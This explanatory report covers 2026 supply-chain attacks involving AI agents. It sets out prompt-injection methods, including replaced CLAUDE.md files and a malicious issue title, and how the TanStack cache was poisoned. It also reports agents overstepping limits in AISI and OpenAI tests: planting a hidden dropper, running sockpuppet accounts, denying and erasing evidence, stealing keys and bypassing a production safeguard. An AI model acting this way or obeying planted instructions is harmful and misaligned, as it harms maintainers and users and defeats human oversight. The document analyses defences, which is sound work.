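GitHub's new download rule would have blocked the attacks on awesome-go and ambient-code, judging by the workflow settings Sharma describes. It would not have stopped the attacks on Akri, Microsoft and Datadog, which Sharma traces to jobs triggered by comments.

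### Instructions planted for AI reviewers

ambient-code used Claude Code to review pull requests, in a workflow that any GitHub user could start. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md for a project's instructions, and hackerbot-claw's pull request replaced that file. The new text told the reviewer to deface the project's front page, commit the change and post a false approval.

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, did none of this and posted a warning within 82 seconds. Twelve minutes later, the attacker tried again with instructions disguised as ordinary review guidelines, and Claude Code recognised those too. The rules protecting Datadog's main branch also held, although Sharma calls Claude Code's response the only defence in the campaign that did.

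The project had also limited the reviewer's commands so that it could read pull requests and post comments but not edit files or commit code. If the model had followed the instructions, these limits would still have prevented the defacement. They would not have prevented the false approval, which only required posting a comment, and a maintainer who trusted that approval might then have merged the change.

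Datadog's issue-sorting bot, also based on Claude, received planted instructions too and ignored them. Hamsen and colleagues still warn against relying on this resistance. They cite Anthropic's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, a 21.7% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.24%, and an attacker who tried once on each of 1,000 projects would have a 91% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent and newer models may resist better, but an attacker with an agent can easily make a thousand attempts.

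### The issue title that misled Cline's bot

Another Claude-based bot had failed earlier that month. The maintainers of Cline, a popular AI coding assistant, used Claude Code to sort new GitHub issues. Anyone could open an issue, and the bot could run commands and write files. Its prompt included the issue's title, so a title that looked like a technical error message could get the bot to run a stranger's command (Willison, 2026).

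*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* reports that the researcher Adnan Khan discovered the weakness and that Cline had known about it since 1 January. It also found that someone else noticed Khan's test before he published his findings. The AI Incident Database quotes Khan as saying that he had tested only on a copy of the repository.

On 9 February, Khan published an attack chain that combined the misled bot with cache poisoning and badly separated credentials. Eight days later, an unknown attacker exploited the flaw, obtained an npm publishing token and used it to release a bad version of Cline's command-line tool, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026). That version, Cline 2.3.0, stayed current for about eight hours.

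The new version contained an installation script that installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent. The rest of the package matched the previous release, according to the advisory that Miggo reproduces. OpenClaw isn't malicious and the script didn't start its background service, so the security company Endor Labs considered the impact low. An attacker with the same token could have installed malware instead.

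The Cline and ambient-code cases aren't a fair test of the models, because the planted texts differed and Cline's bot may have used another version of Claude. The bots' permissions differed more clearly. Cline's bot could run an attacker's program, but ambient-code's reviewer could not have done so even if it had tried to follow the planted text.

Provenance could have exposed the bad Cline release if npm or its users had expected a record from Cline's pipeline. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), advised maintainers to turn off publishing with ordinary tokens and users to watch for releases that suddenly lack provenance. A rebuilder would have easily found the altered file, since it was the only difference. Signed commits would not have helped, because the attacker didn't need to commit anything to Cline's code.

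An SBOM based on declared dependencies would probably have missed OpenClaw, which a script installed separately, but it could have shown who had Cline 2.3.0. npm's installer now skips such scripts by default. The remedy for the bot itself was to remove its ability to run commands and isolate its job from anything a release job would later use.

Cline responded by moving its npm releases to trusted publishing with provenance. TanStack was already using both when attackers got into its pipeline three months later.

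### TanStack, 11 May 2026

TanStack makes JavaScript libraries for building web applications. Tanner Linsley published a detailed account on TanStack's blog on the day of the attack, and traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces it. All times are in UTC.

On 10 May, the attacker copied the TanStack Router repository under an unrelated name to hide the copy from searches. The attacker then added a malicious program in a commit whose listed author was "claude", with an email address that did not belong to Anthropic's model, and opened a pull request at 10:49 the next morning. TanStack's normal tests required a maintainer's approval and never received it, but a workflow that measured the size of the built libraries started immediately because it used `pull_request_target`.

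At 11:11, that workflow ran the malicious program, which altered the job's store of downloaded packages. At 11:29, the job saved this store to the project's cache under the name that the release job would look up. Two minutes later, the attacker replaced the pull request's contents with TanStack's current code, so that it showed no changes, and closed it.

The workflow's author had foreseen some of the danger and given the job read-only permissions. But these permissions didn't apply to the cache, which jobs write to with a separate credential.

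Nothing more happened for almost eight hours. At 19:15, a maintainer merged a legitimate fix from another contributor, which started a release. The release job restored the poisoned cache, which started the malware. The job's tests failed, so it skipped its publishing step, but the malware took the job's identity token from memory and sent its packages directly to npm at 19:20. Another merge had meanwhile started a second release, and the same thing happened there at 19:26.

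OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) records that the attacker published 84 malicious versions in those six minutes, two for each of 42 packages. An outside researcher raised the alarm at about 19:50. TanStack couldn't withdraw most of the versions itself, because npm doesn't allow this once other packages depend on them.

The malware stole passwords and keys from machines that installed it. If a victim maintained other npm packages, it published infected versions of those too, and eventually spread to more than 170 packages. The attack also affected Grafana Labs, whose *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the incident was limited to the company's GitHub environment.

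The security company Socket suspects TeamPCP of the attack, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*. Nothing in Linsley's account suggests that an AI agent carried out the attack by itself, and the false "claude" name is not evidence that one did. But an agent could have followed the same steps, since the attack needed only a GitHub account, a pull request and published techniques.

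### Whether the attack defeated SLSA Level 3

All 84 versions had valid provenance. According to the SLSA project, npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and the isolation required for Level 3 would have blocked the attacker's route. The project was responding to several reports that described the provenance as Level 3, which implied that SLSA's strictest build level had failed.

SLSA has an interest in defending its own specification, but its argument is sound. The attacker relied on the shared cache, and a platform that let a pull request's job poison a release would not have met the Level 3 requirements. The reports were wrong to treat a genuine signature as evidence that the build was well isolated.

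The packages' records named TanStack's real repository, release workflow, main branch and build platform, so even a user who checked all of these would have accepted them. Comparing them with the previous release, as OpenSSF suggests, would also have found nothing wrong.

Level 3 would also not have protected every credential in the release job. It protects the key that signs the provenance, but not the token that npm's trusted publishing uses to authorise the upload. Malware that came in through a compromised dependency instead of the cache might still have stolen that token and uploaded a package. Level 3 would then help only if npm or its users rejected any package without a Level 3 record.

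### The clue in the failed runs

GitHub marked both runs that published the malicious packages as failed. This was a strong sign that something was wrong, because TanStack's workflow was supposed to publish only after its tests passed. SLSA points out that standard tools for checking provenance ignore a run's outcome, and that an alert for packages from failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes.

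npm could not have used this clue at the moment of upload. The first packages arrived at 19:20:39, and the run ended in failure eight seconds later. In the second run, the gap was six seconds. But if npm had held each new version until its run finished, it could have rejected both batches. An automatic alert after the first failure would have given TanStack about five and a half minutes to stop the second.

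Linsley thinks it was lucky that the tests failed. If the attacker had written malware that didn't break the tests, the runs might have succeeded and the malicious packages might have gone unnoticed for hours. Checking for failed runs takes little effort and is worth doing, but the next attacker will probably know about this check.

### What else could have protected TanStack's users

If TanStack's builds were reproducible, a rebuilder's packages would have differed from the malicious ones, which contained an extra file of about 2.3 MB. But the malware ran as soon as someone installed a package, so the comparison would have protected only users who waited for it before installing. Users could have avoided the wait by installing the rebuilder's own copies.

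Neither signed commits nor a rule requiring two reviewers would have helped, because the commits that triggered the releases were legitimate and the malicious code never entered the official branch.

Comparing an SBOM with a list of approved components might have flagged @tanstack/setup, a new dependency that each malicious package declared. It did not exist on npm. Its address appeared to point to TanStack's own repository, because GitHub also serves commits from forks through the original repository's address. An SBOM made after installation would probably have missed the dependency, because it was designed to fail to install after its script had run, and npm then removed it.

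Changes to the workflow could have stopped the attack much earlier. TanStack could have measured the size of its libraries in an ordinary `pull_request` job with no access to the release cache. GitHub's later rule for untrusted triggers would have let the original job read that cache but not write to it. The newer version of the download step would also have blocked the job, but TanStack had pinned version 6.0.2 and would have had to upgrade first.

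Following PyPI's advice to publish from a separate, short job would have kept the token away from the malware in the test job. That alone would not have been enough, because malware in the build job could still have altered the packages before the publishing job uploaded them.

The security company Lupin & Holmes reports in *TanStack Compromised* (2026) that its scanner had identified the whole attack chain, from the pull request to the release job, 25 days before the attack.

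After the attack, TanStack turned off its caches, pinned third-party components to exact commits and planned to scan every pull request for unsafe workflow changes, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. It also replaced `pull_request_target` with `workflow_run`, another trigger that can give a job the project's privileges. Hamsen and colleagues advise projects to avoid `workflow_run`. TanStack considered restricting who could open pull requests, which would also have kept out honest newcomers.

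## Reported attacks on maintainers and registries: myNetwork and RubyGems

The attackers at Trivy and TanStack did not need a maintainer's approval, because the build pipelines ran their code before anyone had accepted it. An agent can also try to persuade a maintainer to merge harmful code, as one did during a British government test in July 2026. Persuasion is easier for an account with a good record, and in February an agent built such a record within days. Agents can also bypass maintainers by publishing their own packages, as they did on the Ruby registry RubyGems in May 2026.

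### Kai Gritun's merged pull requests

That month, Nolan Lawson, who maintains the JavaScript database PouchDB, got an email from Kai Gritun, a sender claiming to be an autonomous AI agent with at least six merged pull requests on OpenClaw. The sender offered to work on PouchDB's open issues and to "start small to prove quality".

CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that Kai Gritun's GitHub account was created on 1 February. Within days, it had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories, and 22 projects had accepted a total of 23 commits. It had approached some widely used projects, including the development tool Nx and Cloudflare's software kit for developers. The GitHub profile didn't mention that Kai Gritun was an agent, and Lawson learned this only from the email.

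Nobody has reported anything harmful in the 23 commits. They passed human review, and the security company Socket, where Lawson works, agreed that they had improved the projects, but it worried about what such an account could do next. Kai Gritun also advertised paid help with setting up OpenClaw, which Socket took as a sign of "reputation farming", or collecting merged changes to look trustworthy. Socket argued that an attacker could gain trust the same way, much faster than the roughly two years the XZ Utils attacker needed.

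The commercial motive is plausible, since the account was selling something and plenty of human freelancers contribute to open source for the same reason. Socket inferred the attack, and there is no evidence that Kai Gritun or its operator planned one. The comparison with XZ Utils also leaves out the step of gaining access. Jia Tan worked on a single project until he could publish its releases, whereas almost every project that accepted Kai Gritun's work had accepted just one commit. One merged fix rarely earns anyone the right to merge, but it may make maintainers more receptive to the next pull request, or exempt the account from limits they lift for people with enough merged changes.

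Eugene Neelou of the security company Wallarm, quoted by CSO Online, wants projects to rely on provenance and enforceable rules instead of a maintainer's intuition. Kai Gritun's commits would presumably have passed such checks, and rightly so. But a harmful commit from the same account could also pass if it met the project's rules and the reviewer missed the problem.

### AISI's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests what advanced AI models can do. In some tests, an agent tries to break into a simulated network called a cyber range. In late July 2026, AISI compared seven models on two versions of a range. AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs, and lists 19 such actions.

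| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. These rates are a poor basis for comparing the models. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI has not shown that both models faced the same conditions. Some agents also left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort.

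AISI had deliberately made the test permissive. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters against misuse. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI also had no monitoring that could block an action as it happened.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that some agents on the harder range were also given the prompt for the easier one by mistake. In the two most serious runs, that prompt ruled out the intended way into the network, according to Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*, published by Socket. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules, but says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still went out of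 bounds.

### The pull request to myNetwork

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. The agent searched the internet for words from the range's fictional setting and found a repository with a matching name. This led it to a developer whose email domain matched an entry in the records on the agent's machine. Both matches were coincidences, but the agent concluded that the developer's software was part of the exercise. It planned to insert malware into one of the developer's projects, myNetwork, and wait for an automatic update to carry the malware into the simulated network.

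The plan could not have worked, because myNetwork had no connection to the test, but the agent carried it out carefully. It researched the maintainer and estimated from the project's commit history when they would be online. It then used the name miraholt31 to open a pull request that fixed a real bug but also contained a hidden dropper, a small program that downloads and runs other malware. The agent took steps to keep automated tests from exposing the dropper, and replaced it twice after people objected.

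It tried other methods at the same time. In an issue on myPhotos, another project by the same developer, it planted instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read the page. It also emailed two developers under invented names and sent five file transfers. Two carried malware, and it used the other three to urge the maintainer to merge and release the change. Gooding notes that AISI could not determine whether anyone opened them.

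Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the hidden code and publicly warned the maintainer that it was malware, according to Reuters' *How Turkish student blew whistle on rogue AI hacking attempt* (2026). The agent denied this, rewrote the branch's history to remove the evidence and described the malicious code as a leftover from private testing.

The agent then joined the discussion from a second account, lbrandt-dev, posing as a myNetwork user who had reviewed the change and found nothing wrong. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a summary of the model's reasoning, including a plan to delay the comment so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". miraholt31 then thanked lbrandt-dev for the "independent verification".

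Demir did not know that he was arguing with an AI agent, and SC Media reports that the two accounts made him doubt his conclusion. Running the code in an isolated environment and assessing it with Claude's help confirmed that it was malicious. The test briefly let the agent run commands inside Demir's container, but the agent did not escape the container or obtain any credentials. The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons.

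AISI learned of all this only on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through the anonymity network Tor. It stopped every run within an hour and then reviewed all 212,840 messages from the test.

### What AISI concluded

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It warns that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot tell how likely they would be elsewhere. It also doesn't know whether the agent understood that it was deceiving real people. SC Media reports that the agent sometimes reasoned as if it were in the real world and sometimes as if it were inside the test.

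This uncertainty makes no difference to a maintainer who receives the pull request, but it matters for predicting what agents will do in ordinary work. If the agent thought miraholt31's victims were characters in an exercise, it might behave better towards people it knew to be real. But if it knew they were real and carried on, a developer's agent might also deceive a maintainer when a task is difficult.

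Willison was not at all surprised that agents with open internet access and no cyber classifiers attacked real targets. AISI did not expect behaviour this severe, though it admits that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider. An attacker with a capable enough model could deliberately choose equally permissive conditions, so the test is better evidence of what a hostile person's agent might do than of what a volunteer's coding assistant is likely to do by accident.

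AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". At myNetwork, it also depended on luck, because Demir was a bystander, and a busier student might have looked at another project or given up when two people told him he was wrong. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since searched about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour.

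### If the maintainer had merged the change

The dropper would have compromised anyone who worked on myNetwork's code. The Hacker News adds that it would also have reached anyone who later downloaded the installers, because the project's release workflow would have included the dropper in them.

Neither build provenance nor rebuilding would normally have prevented this. As with the flawed change to the date library, the provenance record would have been correct and the rebuilders' hashes would have matched.

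One possible exception is if the dropper had run during the build and downloaded something that altered the package. The attacker's server could then have sent different files to different builders, whose results would not have matched. A build machine with no internet access would have blocked the download.

Signed commits would not have exposed the second account, because the agent could have created a separate key for each account. But if miraholt31 had signed the original commit and Demir had kept a copy, the agent could not plausibly have denied writing the malicious lines.

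As with XZ Utils, SBOMs would have helped companies only after someone had exposed the malware.

Requiring approval from two trusted people would have given the project another chance to notice the problem, if it had a second trusted person. The endorsement from lbrandt-dev would not have counted as an approval, but it was meant to sway the maintainer, and a second reviewer would have read the same comment and might have been reassured too.

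Limits on newcomers would have worked better against this agent. It created its accounts during the test, so they were at most a few days old. Even a one-week waiting period would have kept the pull request out until after AISI had shut the agent down, and a vouching system would have done the same. An attacker with more time could wait out the week or first get harmless changes merged, as Kai Gritun did.

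Projects that restrict newcomers should still let them comment. Demir and miraholt31 were both strangers to myNetwork, so limiting the whole discussion to known contributors would have kept Demir's warning out of it.

### Services that run whatever people publish

One Mythos 5 agent in AISI's test put malicious package information into repositories that GitHub's Dependabot was processing, which did not require persuading anyone. Gooding reports that the agent's code ran in at least 53 of Dependabot's containers, although AISI found no sign that it escaped from them.

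In a separate test by Anthropic, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. The package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI removed it. It stole credentials from a security company's automated scanner, which had downloaded the package to check whether it was safe.

A similar weak point exists in RubyDoc.info, a separate website that automatically builds documentation for every package on RubyGems. It uses a tool called YARD. Heaton (2026), in *AI agents attacked RubyGems, and nobody noticed for months*, cites the Ruby developer Aaron Patterson, who examined the code and found that YARD will run a script contained in a package. Anyone who could publish a package could therefore run code on RubyDoc's servers, even if nobody installed the package.

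### The RubyGems uploads of May 2026

On 11 and 12 May, agents submitted more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, according to the timeline in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026). The registry closed new sign-ups for four days, and a member of its security team called the uploads a "major malicious attack". By 13 May, these uploads had stopped and RubyGems had removed over 500 malicious packages.

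Other counts differ widely. Socket tracked 155 packages, while Mend's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* describes tens of thousands, pushed by thousands of accounts. The counts probably differ because Socket counted packages that fitted one pattern, Kitts and colleagues counted those they attribute to the agents, and Mend seems to have counted every package pushed during the attack. If Mend is right, researchers have linked only a small share of the packages to the agents.

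The purpose was unclear at the time. Many of the packages collected public meeting calendars and agendas from the websites of three London councils, Lambeth, Wandsworth and Southwark. Socket considered several explanations, including spam, an experiment with self-spreading code, and a data-collection program misusing the registry as storage. Marty Haught of Ruby Central, which runs the registry, called the activity "a coordinated spam-publishing campaign".

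Kitts and colleagues think the agents were doing web-lookup tasks. An agent could publish a package containing a script and let RubyDoc's server fetch the council's pages. One agent described its script in a code comment as a "malicious crawler". Kitts and colleagues do not know why the agents chose such a roundabout method. Perhaps the agents could not reach those pages directly.

### The attempt on users' keys

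The agents also tried to steal other people's API keys, the long-lived passwords that publishing tools use. They had found a flaw that RubyGems did not know about. When someone signed in with an older version of the RubyGems program, the registry created a new key and sent it through a network of servers that keep copies of common responses. For up to an hour, a server could send the same key to the next person who requested one.

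Luke Marshall, a security researcher at Truffle Security, independently reported the flaw on 6 July, and RubyGems fixed it three days later. RubyGems' *Security advisory* (2026) explains that a stolen key would have let someone publish a new version of any package the key's owner controlled, withdraw existing versions or add themselves as an owner. It would not have let them alter a version already public.

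Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the agents obtained a key, and OpenAI may not be able to either. RubyGems found no malicious use in its logs, but the logs cover only a recent period, and the flaw may have existed for about nine years. The registry also records everything done with a key under its owner's name, so an upload made with a stolen key looks much like one made by the owner. RubyGems concluded it could not rule out abuse and revoked every key of the affected type.

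### The evidence that the agents were OpenAI's

Kitts and colleagues published their findings on 11 September, four months after the flood. Their only evidence was the packages and conversations with RubyGems and RubyDoc.

Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, rated a sample of the packages as entirely AI-written. This suggests that a language model wrote them, but not which company's model. Hundreds of package names contained the letters "oai", and 15 packages listed "oai" as their author. These names hint at a source but don't confirm it, because anyone can use any name, as the TanStack attacker did with "claude".

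The resemblance to another incident is stronger evidence. In early September, researchers including Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx revealed that agents doing web research had left each other messages on public wikis. OpenAI confirmed that those agents were its own. The RubyGems agents looked for similar files and used some of the same tricks, such as fetching pages through the public service r.jina.ai. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, considers this resemblance the most convincing point.

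The attribution is probably right. Many agents may use r.jina.ai, so that overlap alone would prove little. But the wiki activity was not public in May, so somebody trying to frame OpenAI could hardly have known what to imitate.

Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* that OpenAI was investigating the report by 15 September. The company has the agents' reasoning logs, which could show who gave the agents the task, whether anyone at OpenAI noticed, and why the agents sought the keys. Kitts and colleagues report that OpenAI had not told RubyGems about its role. Willison concludes that OpenAI either failed to find the attack in its own records after two similar incidents, or knew about it and kept quiet.

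Although the agents do not seem to have set out to harm Ruby developers, trying to take other people's keys is an attack, whatever the keys are for. RubyGems maintainers lost several days to the clean-up, and newcomers could not register.

### What would have limited the RubyGems uploads

Signed commits were irrelevant because the agents did not contribute code to anyone's project. Provenance would have done little to stop the flood of packages, because they had new names and the registry had no earlier releases to compare them with. Even if RubyGems had required a provenance record for every upload, an agent could have got a genuine one by building the package from its own repository.

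Rebuilding such a package would have been of little use because it would have produced the same file. SBOMs would not have helped much either, because the code ran on RubyDoc's servers without anyone adding the packages to a product.

Provenance would have helped if the agents had stolen a key and used it to release a malicious version of a popular package, because that version would have lacked the provenance record users expected from the real project's pipeline. However, an agent could also have used the stolen key to register a new trusted publisher, and the registration would have remained after RubyGems revoked the key. The agent could then have published from its own pipeline with a valid record, and only someone who checked the repository's name would have noticed.

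Two-factor login was a more direct defence. If the owner had turned it on for requests made with keys, a thief could not have used a stolen key to publish, withdraw versions or change owners. RubyGems is considering requiring it for more accounts. Trusted publishing also avoided the problem because its short-lived keys never passed through the faulty sign-in.

Limiting how many packages a new account could publish would have reduced the flood only if accounts were hard to create. With a limit of five packages in an account's first two days, for example, the agents would have needed 400 accounts to publish 2,000 packages. Mend counted thousands of attacker-controlled accounts, which were easy to create because the agents had found a way around the registry's email confirmation.

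RubyGems tightened its limits and its firewall, according to Corgea, another security company. Closing sign-ups also stopped the flood temporarily, but it kept out every honest newcomer that week. Kitts and colleagues found five more packages from the agents in late May and another 83 on 18 June.

Limiting the number of packages would not have protected RubyDoc, because one package was enough to run code there. Isolating the documentation builds would have protected it much better. RubyDoc could run each build in a temporary container with no internet access or passwords, then delete the container. An agent's script would still have run, but it could not have fetched a council's website or sent anything out. RubyDoc could also have turned off scripts completely, though some honest projects may need them to generate their documentation.

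The registry had to repair its own sign-in to stop the keys from leaking. RubyGems says that someone without an account could have collected them by sending the server repeated requests, so isolation, limits on new accounts and safer documentation builds would not have been enough.

RubyGems had to make another repair in November. ThreatRoundup's *One Push Key Was All It Took to Run Code on RubyGems.org* (2026) describes a flaw in how the registry processed the description inside an uploaded package. In a local test, the maintainers combined it with a bug in the Ruby language and ran code on the part of the registry that handles uploads. Any account with a publishing key could have tried this, including one that had completed a probation period. The maintainers checked 29,100 packages from the previous month and found no sign of an attack, but they had not kept the records needed to rule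 out earlier attempts.

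## Controlled tests of agents and of their checks

Reports of attacks can't show how often agents attack or how often a check would stop them, because unnoticed attacks go unreported and nobody counts the tasks that agents finish without attacking anyone. Researchers can measure both rates in controlled tests because they choose the task and record everything the agent does, but the test conditions are often unlike those in a volunteer project.

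### AISI's simulated attacks on open-source projects

After Mythos 5 tried to plant malware in myNetwork, AISI tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would do something similar, this time without access to a real network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the test, which used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate an entire scenario. When Astra ran a command, another model wrote plausible output, and if Astra opened a pull request, a model wrote the response.

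AISI ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, according to *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026). Many runs started in the middle of a task, with a summary of work that Astra had supposedly already done, which let AISI study the late stages of a long task without running all of it. Agents on long tasks write such summaries, called compaction messages, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The task was always a difficult cybersecurity challenge on which earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be available by accident.

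Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, describes a typical attack. Astra had been asked only to complete the challenge. It picked an outside software project, wrote malicious code for it and created fake identities to submit the code for review. Sometimes it sent harmless contributions first or posted supportive comments from other fake accounts, and in some runs it argued against accurate security reviews.

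The first figures appeared in OpenAI's system card, the safety document released with the model on 3 September. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports them. AISI published its own report on 28 September. The table combines the two sets of figures.

| Source | What Astra knew about the limits | Runs with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Nothing explicit about internet access | 60 of 499 (12%) |
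| System card | Internet access forbidden | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
| AISI's report, main result | Original instructions | 29.2% |
| AISI's report, the 10 scenarios most likely to trigger attacks | Original instructions | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| AISI's report, the same 10 scenarios | Anything not listed is out of scope | 4 of 49 (8%) |

The main results of 12% and 29.2% are too far apart to come from the same scenarios counted in the same way. Astra has no single attack rate, because the result depends heavily on which scenarios testers include.

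Clear limits have a more consistent effect. Forbidding internet access cut the rate by a factor of 30, and the plainer rule about scope cut it by a factor of about six in the hardest scenarios. Anyone who runs an agent can quickly write such a rule, but a maintainer who receives the agent's pull request doesn't control its instructions and usually can't see them.

### What hard tasks and automated replies do to the rate

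AISI chose challenges that were going badly, which probably raised the rate. One of Astra's justifications for attacking was that no other route remained, and an agent with an easy task would seldom have reason to think that. The published comparisons don't include easy challenges, so we can't tell from them how much of the rate is due to difficulty. An agent fixing how a library handles 29 February has a legitimate way to finish, but there may be none for an agent told to get a change accepted by a project that keeps refusing it.

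The simulated replies also mattered. Gooding reports that in a set of runs chosen because they were more likely to go out of bounds, Astra considered the limits of its task every time and tried to ask permission 81% of the time. The only reply it could get was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. It went ahead after such messages 27% of the time, and in some cases it had already written in its reasoning that no human had sent them. A person who answered "no" might have stopped many of these attacks. But some developers leave agents working overnight with a script that approves every request, and those agents would be in much the same position as Astra.

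Astra also often suspected that it was in a simulation, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked because it believed nobody could be hurt, the results are weaker evidence of how it would act in real projects. In separate tests by Apollo Research, 50.6% of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting mentioned that it was being evaluated. AISI used the same setting for most of its runs.

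The results are still relevant because an agent can be wrong about its environment. AISI warns that other models have declared real systems to be simulated before taking unauthorised actions in them. Testers can also mislead an agent by accident. OpenAI reported that in July the testing company Irregular told OpenAI models they had no internet access, although a configuration error had given them access.

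Two other features of the design probably raised the rate. AISI had turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which it thinks would have blocked much of the behaviour. The model running each simulation could also go back to an earlier point and try a different approach, and occasionally did. This is a good way to discover what a model might do, but it makes the percentages a less reliable guide to how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

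### A model that behaves better in one test and worse in another

AISI found that Astra attacked more often than its predecessors. GPT-5.6 Sol completed an attack in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, though on a smaller set of tests. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope. In one of OpenAI's tests, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

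Both findings can be true because the tests put the models under different kinds of pressure. The most relevant figures for everyday coding come from OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 tasks drawn from its own staff's use of Codex. A monitoring system flagged 34 of Astra's actions and 73 of Sol's as serious misbehaviour. Astra's rate was about one for every 1,600 tasks. In one case, Astra extracted a service's password and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a deployment script to bypass a production safeguard.

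Careless or overreaching actions by coding agents therefore seem to be rare per task, at least among those that OpenAI's monitor could detect. At the same rate, though, a million open-source tasks would produce more than 600 serious flags. The rate could be higher or lower outside OpenAI, because its employees work on one company's code, with tools and permissions that a volunteer's agent may not have.

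### Whether assistants check software before installing it

Agents also choose and install software, and the four controls could protect them if the agents looked at the evidence. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) tested whether they do. Before the first trial, Shan recorded the method and the main statistical test in a dated deposit, which stayed private until the study came out. Readers can compare the deposit with the published study to see whether the analysis changed after the results were known.

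The study used six real research projects, three for supercomputers and three for quantum computing. Shan made nine copies of each. One was unchanged. Four contained one type of record each: an SBOM, a signed release, a build provenance attestation, or a file listing the project's official communication channels. Another contained all four. Two had a signature or attestation from the wrong identity, as a forged release might. The last had contradictory descriptions of the project, such as a citation of the wrong work.

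In each trial, an assistant received one copy in an isolated container and a request to install it. Container logs recorded which files it opened and which commands it ran, so the results don't depend on the assistant's own account. The main study tested three models in 1,920 trials. Shan then ran a smaller comparison with three other models, using only the unchanged copies and those with all four records.

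| Model | Trials | Opened a record before deciding | Ran a check | Cost per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, run locally | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | None charged |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 360 | 0 | 0 | $0.014 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 360 | 9 | 0 | $0.10 |
| Kimi K2.6 (added) | 72 | 1 | 0 | $0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (added) | 72 | 0 | 0 | $0.07 |
| Claude Fable 5 (added) | 50 | 0 | 0 | $1.00 |

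In the main study, the assistants opened a record in 9 trials, or 0.5%. Shan's summary describes all nine as happening before installation, but in three the assistant ran out of turns or produced unreadable output and never installed anything. No assistant in any trial ran a command to verify a signature or attestation. The forged records therefore made no difference, since an assistant can't discover that the wrong person signed a record without checking the signature.

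The 0.5% figure is weighted heavily toward one weak model, Qwen, which accounts for 1,200 of the 1,920 trials and typically finished in two steps without exploring the project. Without Qwen, the rate is 9 in 720, or 1.25%, which is still very low. The most capable and expensive model, Claude Fable 5, opened nothing in 50 trials, but with so few trials, its true rate could be as high as 7%.

Shan mainly tested whether assistants were more likely to look at records when a project had them. They did so in 8 of 1,344 trials with records and in none of the 384 without, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.50). With so few positive cases, the experiment could hardly have detected an effect, so the useful finding is that assistants rarely looked at records.

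An approval step didn't help either. In half of the trials, a program asked for permission before each command. The assistants opened a record in 3 of these 960 trials, compared with 6 of the 960 without approvals. The experiment shows that having to ask doesn't make an assistant more careful, but it doesn't test the effect of a person who sometimes refuses, because a script granted all 4,498 requests.

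### What the audit means for ordinary projects

The trials differed from everyday work in ways that might have discouraged checking. The assistants had no network connection, so they could not look up a signature in a public log. They were also installing from a folder supplied by the user, who had arguably decided to trust it by asking for the installation. A developer might well skip the check too, but the study had no human group for comparison. Shan also used one fixed prompt for each of the two programs and didn't test prompts that explicitly asked for verification.

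These limits matter less for the practical conclusion that a project publishing provenance can't assume an agent will read it without being told to. Shan recommends building verification into the program that runs the assistant, so that it happens on every installation, whichever model the developer has chosen. A package installer or registry could also verify packages. An installer that rejects a bad signature protects the user even if the model never reads the provenance.

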